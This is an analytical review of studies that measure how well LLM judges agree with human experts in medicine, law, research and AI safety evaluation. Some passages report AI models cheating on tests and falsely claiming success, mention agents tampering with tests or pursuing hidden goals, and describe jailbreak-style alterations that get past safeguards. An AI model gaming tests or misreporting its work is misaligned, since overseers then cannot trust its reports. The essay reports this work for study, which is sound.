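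How visible the evidence is therefore seems to predict agreement between judges and experts better than how subjective the task is. The review *Artificial Authority* similarly finds that judges can approximate clinicians' ratings when rubrics describe observable properties. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, physicians and an LLM judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four clearly defined categories. They agreed on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852, and the judge was neither more lenient nor harsher than the physicians overall.

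In one study of clinical summaries covered by Li and colleagues, however, judges did poorly on redundancy and grammar, which are both visible in the text. On some measures, BERTScore, an older automatic metric that compares a summary's wording with a reference text, tracked the experts' scores better than the judges did.

A checklist doesn't guarantee agreement either. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade 67 dialogues from a clinical skills exam, in which students move between stations and interview simulated patients. The correlation with human graders was only 0.33 over all 14 stations, but 0.82 on the stations that involved only a patient and no documents. The judge may have struggled with the documents or lacked information that the human graders used.

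### Eleven clinical criteria

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on eleven separate criteria. Five judges and six clinicians evaluated responses to questions that Rwandan health workers had asked. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of second opinions on difficult medical cases, cites this study.

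The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. Williams and colleagues then combined judges into juries, so that lenient and harsh judges would balance each other, but this improved agreement on only one more criterion.

The small gain suggests that strictness wasn't the main problem. If the judges had differed from the clinicians only in strictness, a well-balanced jury should have removed most of the difference. More likely, the judges also ranked the responses differently from the clinicians. The juries might also have been poorly balanced, since the biases of a lenient judge and a harsh one cancel only if they are about equally large on the same criterion.

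If a judge matches clinicians on four of eleven criteria, a single overall score mixes the trustworthy verdicts with the others. It also hides the problem, because excessive harshness on one criterion may offset excessive leniency on another. Li and colleagues, who reviewed an earlier version of the study, report that judging was less reliable and more expensive when the text was in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

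Because of these results, Bokov and colleagues checked their own judge separately on each criterion. Six physicians rated opinions on 110 cases, and an automated search then looked for extra instructions that would bring the judge's ratings closest to the physicians' on each criterion. The judge's error still varied by criterion. Bokov and colleagues also cite a multicentre study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators on real cases.

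### Finding a legal argument and grading it

Legal reasoning can be broken into steps, so a study can measure separately whether each step is present and how good it is. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) did this with model-written reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three human annotators and three recent LLM judges recorded whether each step occurred and scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on several criteria.

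The judges matched the human labels on whether a step occurred 96% to 98% of the time. The three annotators split two to one in 11 of 240 cases. Each split means two of the three pairs disagreed, so any two annotators agreed about 97% of the time on average. The judges agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence that the judges are accurate if nearly every step was present, because a judge that always answered "yes" would also score well.

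The judges did much worse on quality. GPT-5.5 matched the human ranking best, with a correlation of only 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7 gave lower scores than the humans, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most lenient of the three on conciseness. The ranking of the three tested set-ups was still stable across judges, which the study attributes to a pattern that the models share and that differs from human judgment.

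The Thai bar-exam essay shows a similar split. The LLM judges noticed the same omission as the harshest examiner but penalised it less. The examiners' marks differed by up to seven points, while the judges' marks differed by at most half a point. The judges' close agreement is misleading for predicting an individual examiner's mark, because it hides how uncertain that mark is.

One essay can't show how often this happens. But both legal examples suggest that an LLM judge can be good at finding the parts of an argument without weighing them as a lawyer would, so a high detection score is not evidence that it can grade.

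### Research tasks with definite answers

Some of the clearest judge failures are in research, because on many research tasks an expert can say exactly what the judge got wrong. Li and colleagues describe a judge based on GPT-4o that evaluated clinical trial designs, partly by checking how well two sets of items matched. The judge sometimes changed the matching problem and based its verdict on the changed version.

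Judges also had trouble extracting relations from biomedical papers, such as which substance acts on which disease. Even judges adapted to the field struggled with complex relations, ambiguous terms and connections that the text only implied. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with human annotators on whether medical concepts were valid (kappa 0.78), but its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts.

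These tasks have more definite answers than an essay does, so a lack of right answers can't explain the results. The results fit the earlier finding that a judge does badly on checkable questions when it can't work out the answer itself. A study that finds low agreement on open-ended research reports would therefore need to rule out that the judge lacked the knowledge before concluding that the agreement was low because the task was open-ended.

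### What agreement among judges is worth

Many evaluators have no expert labels and check their judges against each other instead. If a question has one right answer and two judges disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. But two judges can also agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if they often make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 70% of the time. On some items, they all give the same verdict because of something they have in common, such as similar training data. On the rest, they make mistakes independently.

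| Items with a shared verdict | How often all three agree | How often they are right when they agree | Share of one judge's errors that a split reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 93% | 91% |
| Half | 69% | 76% | 46% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 0% |

The judges are equally accurate in every row. As they share more verdicts, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. An evaluator who sees only the second column might think the last row shows the best panel, although that panel is no better than one judge.

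Disagreement between judges is informative in both of the first two rows. When the judges disagree, each is right only 57% of the time, compared with 70% overall. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which answers an expert should read, but agreement doesn't show that an answer is safe to skip. On HealthBench, judges repeated one another's errors about twice as often as independent judges would have.

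*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* finds that judges can agree with each other and still miss what people value. The published figures from *M-GATE* allow a rough check of whether this happens in translation. Three judges and three people scored the same 300 items. The correlation between two judges averaged 0.83, and the correlation between two people averaged 0.71. If judges and people had the same underlying view of each item and differed only by independent random error, the judges' average score and the people's average score should correlate at

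$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.71}{1 + 2 \times 0.71} \times \frac{3 \times 0.83}{1 + 2 \times 0.83}} \approx 0.91$$

The actual correlation was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.82. The judges therefore seem to share a standard that is close to the human one but not the same. *M-GATE* presents 0.78 as at least as high as the agreement among the annotators, which was 0.71. That comparison favors the judges, because the 0.78 was measured against the average of three people's scores, and averaging removes much of the random error that lowers the correlation between two individuals.

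LLM judges sometimes agree with people at least as much as they agree with each other. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the judges' kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi, while the kappas between pairs of judges were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.51. These results show no sign of a strong pattern that the models share and the humans don't, perhaps because clinicians had defined the criteria in detail.

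The three judges' majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. A majority vote can let two weaker judges overrule the best one. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* got better results from a jury of ten models, which checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. The jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, substantially higher than any single judge's. The larger jury and narrower question may have helped because more of the judges' mistakes were independent and cancelled out.

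Disagreement is also harder to interpret when the task has no single right answer. *JudgeProfile* finds that judges often agree about the attributes of two answers and still choose different winners. Suppose two judges give one answer 9 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and another answer 6 for accuracy and 9 for warmth. A judge that weights accuracy at 70% and warmth at 30% prefers the first answer, by 7.8 to 6.9, while one that weights accuracy at 40% and warmth at 60% prefers the second, by 7.8 to 6.6.

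Neither judge misread the answers. They disagree because the instructions didn't specify how much accuracy should count, and adding more judges would only show which weighting is more common among models. If the judges scored each attribute separately, an evaluator could see whether they read the answers differently or have different priorities. If their priorities differ, someone has to decide how much each attribute should count.

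### Judge error and disagreement among experts

Low agreement between a judge and experts may reflect disagreement among the experts rather than a fault in the judge. To tell the two apart, a study has to report how well the experts agree with each other on the same answers. The ophthalmology study, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, does this for all three of its criteria, using Cohen's kappa.

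| Criterion | Judge and senior ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Senior ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less than they did on completeness. The doctors' agreement with each other shows that higher agreement on completeness was possible, so the judge's shortfall is good evidence of judge error. An average over the three criteria would make the judge look at least as consistent as the doctors, so the shortfall would be easy to miss.

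For *MATRI* (2026), an assistant for maternal health questions, agreement between the judge and the experts on communication was close to zero (weighted kappa 0.045). The experts also agreed poorly with each other about tone, clarity and how alarming an answer was, so this figure is weak evidence about the judge's quality. The developers use the judge mainly to compare versions of the assistant and leave the final assessment of safety to clinicians.

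Such figures are unreliable in small samples, as the French exam study shows. For 12 dialogues, the *French OSCE Dialogue Dataset* reports human agreement of about zero on naturalness, fluency and coherence. Yet the judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human score. If the human scores were pure noise, a judge could predict them that well only by luck, so either the human agreement was higher than it appeared or the 0.76 is a fluke. The rank correlation for the same scores was only 0.45, so one or two unusual dialogues may have produced the higher figure.

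Disagreement among experts limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate or exactly agree with theirs, but it doesn't explain why a judge would be consistently more lenient or harsher than the whole group. Random differences among the six clinicians in the Rwandan study, for instance, wouldn't by themselves make Gemini 2.5 Pro too generous and GPT-5 too harsh. Those results are better evidence of judge error than a low correlation would be.

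The argument is weaker if it compares judges with only one expert. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models express appropriate uncertainty when a question leaves out facts they need. Two independent clinicians labelled the same 50 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. One considered 52% of the answers appropriate and the other 70%. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but so was the other clinician.

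One of the study's authors also labelled the answers and rated 54% as appropriate, so the majority view of the three raters was close to the stricter clinician's. A judge that approved 70% of the answers would look far too lenient against that majority but would match the second clinician's approval rate exactly. For this reason, the study uses both independent clinicians as its main reference. In the study, adding more judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the human ones.

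The legal study is harder to classify. Its annotators' scores were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time, but if nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, this would happen even if the annotators ranked the answers in unrelated orders. In that case, the best judge's correlation of 0.33 could be close to the highest any judge could reach. Similarly, the counselling figure of 0.483 shows judge error only if the experts' own scores for those responses correlated well enough to allow a much higher figure.

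## Judges in AI safety evaluation and alignment research

AI safety researchers use LLM judges to make three kinds of decision. The simplest is whether a response is harmful. To measure how well a model resists misuse, testers send it harmful requests and calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which a judge flags at least one reply as harmful.

Researchers also need to know whether a model behaved as intended, for example whether a coding agent fixed a program or tampered with its tests. There is often far more material than people can read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the main internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review, and people see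 about 50 of them.

The hardest thing to judge is whether research supports its conclusion, such as a claim that a new model is safe to release, because even experts may get this wrong.

### Near-chance accuracy in adversarial tests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits judges on the simplest of these decisions. The researchers sent four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, leaving some unaltered and altering others to get past the models' safeguards. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies, and people labelled only those it had flagged. They rated each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

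The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. (The paper's list of contributions gives 6,442, apparently a misprint.) They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a reply was harmful.

Four other safety-specialised judges then marked the same replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. A different cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would have helped little. On replies from one model, the judge JailJudge rated a random harmful reply as more harmful than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on how the testers had produced the replies.

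The paper attributes this to three differences between these replies and those developers usually use to validate judges. Altered requests can produce garbled text, each model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. These differences also interact. On unaltered requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% on those from a larger Gemma model.

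That 45% is a problem for the explanation, because nobody had altered those requests. The choice of replies probably matters at least as much. Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge marks correctly. A screening judge flags the other 100, and a second judge is right on 57 of them. The second judge is 95.7% accurate on all the replies but 57% accurate on the flagged ones. The audit therefore doesn't contradict the high agreement with people that earlier studies reported. But the attack success rate depends on the flagged replies, where the judge does little better than chance.

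Adversarial testing also differs from ordinary safety grading in how the replies reach the judge. In ordinary grading, the judge marks whatever the model happens to produce. An adversarial tester may keep collecting replies until the judge flags one, and this search finds the judge's false alarms as well as harmful replies. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm among 1,000 harmless replies is

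$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Some methods in the audit produced up to 10,000 replies to a single request. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its finding that the lowest scores were the most common is consistent with the counts. The researchers corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that were harmful. In one comparison, this correction made the method that had looked most effective the least effective.

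The audit's four judges are all fairly old and specialised, so its claim about "state-of-the-art" judges doesn't extend to current general-purpose models. The human labels also record whether the model complied, even if its answer was wrong or useless, so a judge that scores replies on usable information would be marked wrong on some of them only because it uses a different definition. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit can't measure how many harmful ones it missed.

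The best remedy in the paper is to collect several flagged replies to each request before concluding that the model's safeguards failed. The researchers also propose a benchmark of the 41 behaviours that judges marked most accurately, on which average accuracy was 70%. Some of the improvement over the full set is guaranteed, since they chose the behaviours by accuracy. Such a benchmark also leaves out the harms judges are most likely to get wrong.

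### Different standards of safety

Most people would agree that HarmBench's requests are harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found that judges disagree more when the harm is less obvious. Six judges marked GPT-4o-mini's answers to 356 requests on six yes-or-no criteria. 300 of the requests were for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions such as whom to hire. The other 56 concerned overt harms such as violence and crime.

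The table gives the judges' agreement in English. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two judges.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Helpful | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Refuses | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gives warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Explains its decision | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.19 | 0.03 |

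Judges agreed on safety no better than chance for regulated advice. They agreed more on violent requests, partly because GPT-4o-mini mostly refused these or gave standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognise. The type of harm doesn't explain everything, since judges agreed about equally well on explanations in both groups and agreed less on cultural sensitivity when the harm was overt.

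Judges can produce an alpha near zero without guessing if one of them consistently applies a different rule from the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the regulated advice unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges mostly called it safe. If five judges call every answer safe and a sixth calls every answer unsafe, two judges chosen at random agree 67% of the time, yet alpha is −0.2. The actual figures, 74% agreement and an alpha of −0.04, are close to this pattern.

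GPT-4o-mini was also one of the judges, and it gave all 300 of its own regulated answers the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. Three other judges' verdicts were almost as uniform, so this may be leniency that the models share rather than self-preference.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the majority was right, but some verdicts were clearly inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one answer safe in English and unsafe in Hindi translation, citing a lack of warnings, although both versions lacked them. Gemini was generally better at detecting appropriate content than omissions, which may also be why the judge of eye-care answers did worst on completeness.

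### When the policy changes

If judges apply different standards, researchers can write the standard into the prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether judges then follow it. They gave 13 judges, including three specialised in safety, a written policy and asked them whether various requests were safe. Then they changed the policy and kept the requests the same.

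One new policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classified every mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, including requests for self-harm support resources. On a set of French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese prompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

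Removing the original policy from the prompt barely changed the judges' accuracy. They had apparently been applying what they learned in training, which happened to match the policy. An evaluator who tests a judge only under a conventional policy would therefore see high agreement with people and might wrongly conclude that the judge follows instructions.

The judges could usually follow an unfamiliar rule if it had nothing to do with their training. When the policy stated that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges marked every item correctly. The exceptions included the Claude models, which made many errors on harmful requests that didn't mention sport. Alloula and colleagues also kept the two changed policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, and removed any mention of safety. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still fewer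 than they should have.

Neutral labels are therefore worth trying for an evaluator with an unusual policy, such as a newspaper that needs to allow descriptions of violence. However, a judge that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead with false information. Some resistance to adapting may be deliberate, particularly in judges built for safety.

Judges that adapted well to one changed policy tended to adapt well to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. This is some evidence that a ranking of judges can carry over, but it covers only two policies on the same prompts. How well a judge adapted was not reliably related to its accuracy, so measuring agreement with people won't show which judges adapt well.

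Giving judges new facts helped more than giving them new policies. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual prompts gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew them. This fits the earlier evidence on reference answers, where judges seemed to follow the prompt most closely when they had little prior knowledge.

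### From flawed feedback to an overconfident safety assessment

In all of these studies, people could at least in principle decide what the right verdict was. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research in which human verdicts are also unreliable. They consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The product of that research would be an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it:

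1. The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the model's behaviour after release.
2. Human feedback on such judgments is systematically flawed, so agents trained on it keep making the errors that reviewers miss.
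3. The errors are correlated. Agents share weights and training data, reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and assumptions.
4. If researchers combine the papers as though they were independent, the assessment will be overconfident. This can happen even if each paper is right about its own uncertainty.
5. Developers can't rely on trial and error to correct the assessment, because they might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

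A simple calculation shows how much the fourth step could matter. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model has a hidden goal, and ten papers each double the odds that the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety become $2^{10}$ to 1, and the probability of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and provide no more evidence than one, the odds are only 2 to 1, and the probability of a hidden goal is 33%.

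The first step rests on an argument, but a strong one, because nobody can observe how a model behaves after release until it is released. The second has some evidence behind it, since the history of science includes many confident errors and current models often misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But the developers caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The figures are therefore good evidence that models produce misleading work, but weak evidence that reviewers miss it.

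For the third step, the paper gives reasons to expect correlated errors but doesn't measure them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains evidence of them among judges. Three of its judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. These were verdicts on single replies, and errors in research papers may be more or less correlated.

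The fourth step is mathematically sound, but the claim that researchers would overlook the correlation is a prediction. They could look for shared assumptions, and there are existing methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These methods are mentioned by Bowkis and colleagues, who worry that some dependencies will be unknown. Relying on a few decisive papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on whoever selects the papers, and the selector might also be an agent.

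They also claim, mostly on the basis of argument, that errors in research done by AI agents will be harder to find than errors in human research. One reason is that agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for a hidden goal. Another is that agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

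Better human review would help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They discuss two other remedies:

- Researchers could train agents on related tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. An agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, and then have to design a better one. But to know whether the skill has carried over, researchers need a way to evaluate the harder task, which is what they lacked in the first place.
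- They could divide a hard judgment into easier parts, a form of what the field calls scalable oversight. Two agents might debate a claim until a person has to check only one disputed point. Some of the parts will still require judgment, though, and existing methods don't explain how to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing both remedies on questions with known answers. Non-experts could supervise tasks that only an expert can mark, or agents could work on research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could use the same material to test LLM judges of research. These tests would still leave open the transfer question of whether a judge that does well on solved problems also does well on the ones that matter most.

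### Claude's rating of its own share of the work

Developers already use their own models to make fuzzy judgments about AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The nonprofit Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

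In the headline figure, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level AL4, where a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it may do large parts of the task under close human direction. The index depends heavily on a judgment about whether direction was "close". Mint reports that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and none is at AL5, so well over half must be at AL3. If the rating model wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other errors, a true share of 19% would appear as 26%.

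The same error is unlikely to explain the whole increase since February. A rating model that promoted one in ten AL3 tasks would have put the February figure above 1% if at least a tenth of the work was at AL3 at the time. This assumes that the same model rated both months in the same way. If a newer model rated the later month, some of the increase could come from the change of judge.

Self-preference is a concern, but the studies of it tested judgments of quality, while the index measures who did the work. A model might give Claude too much credit because the records describe its output in detail, or too little because people mention its help only in passing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

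People could rate a sample of the same tasks as a check, but their ratings may not be reliable either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report. METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. Raters who see the full record of a task, including what the person asked for and corrected, would probably do better than staff who estimate Claude's share from memory.

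Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor metrics such as this one. A separate outside assessment shows how difficult it can be to publish the results. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That estimate is of speed, so it can't confirm the 26%, which is a share of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others accelerate, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

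## Testing whether a judge can replace human raters

An evaluator who wants to replace human raters with an LLM judge can first have both label the same sample of outputs. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, but a useless judge can score well on it. If the raters pass 90% of outputs, a judge that always answers "pass" agrees with them 90% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

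$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each marker kept its own mix of labels but assigned them at random. The judge that always answers "pass" has a $p_e$ of $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. This equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0.

| Judge's verdicts on 100 outputs, of which 10 fail | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
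|---|---|---|---|
| Always "pass" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Catches 6 failures, wrongly fails 4 good outputs | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |

The other judge is far more useful, although its raw agreement is only two points higher.

A lower kappa on a new task doesn't prove that the judge has become worse, because kappa also depends on how often outputs fail. Suppose the more useful judge is used on a task where only 1% of outputs fail, and its error rates stay the same. It still catches 60% of failures and wrongly fails about 4% of good outputs. Its raw agreement rises to 95%, but its kappa falls to 0.19.

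### Twenty-one judges on two benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The study collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences between two chat replies, raw agreement was 79% to 85%. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51, and every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement.

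Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues give it as the cause. If the three possible labels (first reply, second reply, tie) are equally common, chance agreement is about one third, and a judge with 85% raw agreement should have a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out but kappa apparently includes. Suppose the experts call 20% of pairs ties, and a judge never calls a tie but matches the experts on 85% of the other pairs. Its agreement over all pairs is then 68% and its kappa is 0.47, close to the published figures. In this example, ties account for 17 points of the 38-point gap and chance for the other 21.

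JudgeBench, another of the three benchmarks, has 350 pairs of answers from subjects such as maths and coding, and its labels show which answer in each pair is correct. The table compares eight of the judges on the two benchmarks.

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) |
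| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 (6) | 0.720 (4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) |

The top two judges only swap places, but the order below them changes a lot. Across all 21 judges, the published ranks correlate at about 0.50, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Some of the change is noise, because 12 of the judges have MT-Bench kappas between 0.430 and 0.461, too close together for their order to mean much.

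However, noise can't explain the contrast between Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2.5, which match the experts' preferences equally well even though Kimi is much better at finding the correct answer. An evaluator who chose between them using MT-Bench alone could pick Llama for a task where correctness matters.

The settings may explain some of the other changes in rank. Norman and colleagues turned off DeepSeek V3.2's built-in reasoning, and it ranked ten places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. But Kimi did well on JudgeBench with its reasoning turned off, so this can't be the whole explanation.

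Fifteen of the 21 judges have a higher kappa on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether open-ended tasks are harder to judge, although the result is consistent with that. MT-Bench has ties, and its experts sometimes disagree, which lowers the kappa any judge could reach. It also includes maths and reasoning questions, so it isn't purely open-ended.

### Position bias on the same two benchmarks

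Norman and colleagues also ran a fairer test of transfer, counting how often 17 of the judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The average rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, so position mattered more on the checkable task. Llama 3.3 rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges, fell to about 2%. This fits the argument that cues matter most when a judge can barely tell the answers apart.

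The judges that changed their verdicts most often on one benchmark also tended to do so on the other. The rank correlation, calculated from the published rates, is 0.66 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 0.9). Self-preference on code did not predict self-preference on medical advice. Position bias may transfer better than self-preference, or the correlation may only reflect general ability, because weak judges change their verdicts often on both benchmarks.

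A judge can also be very consistent and still biased. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when given the same prompts repeatedly (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Repeating a prompt therefore reveals random error but not bias. Norman and colleagues recommend that evaluators report kappa, swap the order of answers, repeat each run at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, including one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.

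They also found almost no correlation (at most 0.01) between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. This doesn't contradict the strong effect of length in JudgeBiasBench. The MT-Bench answers also differed in quality, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of length.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Kappa gives a number but not a decision. A kappa of 0.5 may be poor where raters nearly always agree, and close to the human ceiling where they often don't. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual raters. A judge passes if it represents the group about as well as one of its members does. The test has five steps:

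1. At least three raters and the judge label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 outputs.
2. The researcher leaves out one rater. For each output, the researcher checks whose label agrees with more of the remaining raters, the judge's or the left-out rater's.
3. The researcher calculates the share of outputs on which the judge does at least as well as the rater ($\rho^f$) and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge ($\rho^h$). A tie counts towards both.
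4. Because human labels cost more, the researcher subtracts an allowance $\varepsilon$ from the rater's share. The judge beats this rater if a t-test finds that $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
5. The researcher repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

For numerical scores, the researcher measures the distance from the other raters' scores instead of counting matching labels.

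In an invented example, three raters and a judge mark 100 answers as pass or fail. The raters all agree on 75 answers, and the judge disagrees with them on eight of those. Rater A differs from the other two raters on 14 answers, and the judge agrees with the other two on 12 of them. Rater B differs on nine, and the judge agrees with the other two on seven. Rater C differs on two, and the judge agrees with the other two on one.

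If the researcher leaves out rater A, the judge does better on the 12 answers where it agreed with B and C but A did not. A does better on the 8 answers where the judge disagreed with all three raters. The judge and A tie on the other 80, either because they gave the same label or because B and C disagreed, in which case any label matches exactly one of them. The next table gives the results for all three raters with an allowance of 0.1.

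| Rater left out | Judge better | Rater better | Tied | $\rho^f$ | $\rho^h$ | p-value | Judge beats rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.001 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 8 | 85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.011 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 8 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.15 | No |

The judge passes because it beats two of the three raters. But it beats B only because of the allowance $\varepsilon$, since B represented the group slightly better than the judge did. With no allowance, the judge would not beat any rater, because even its lead over A is too small to be statistically significant. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide the result, so a researcher should fix it before seeing the labels.

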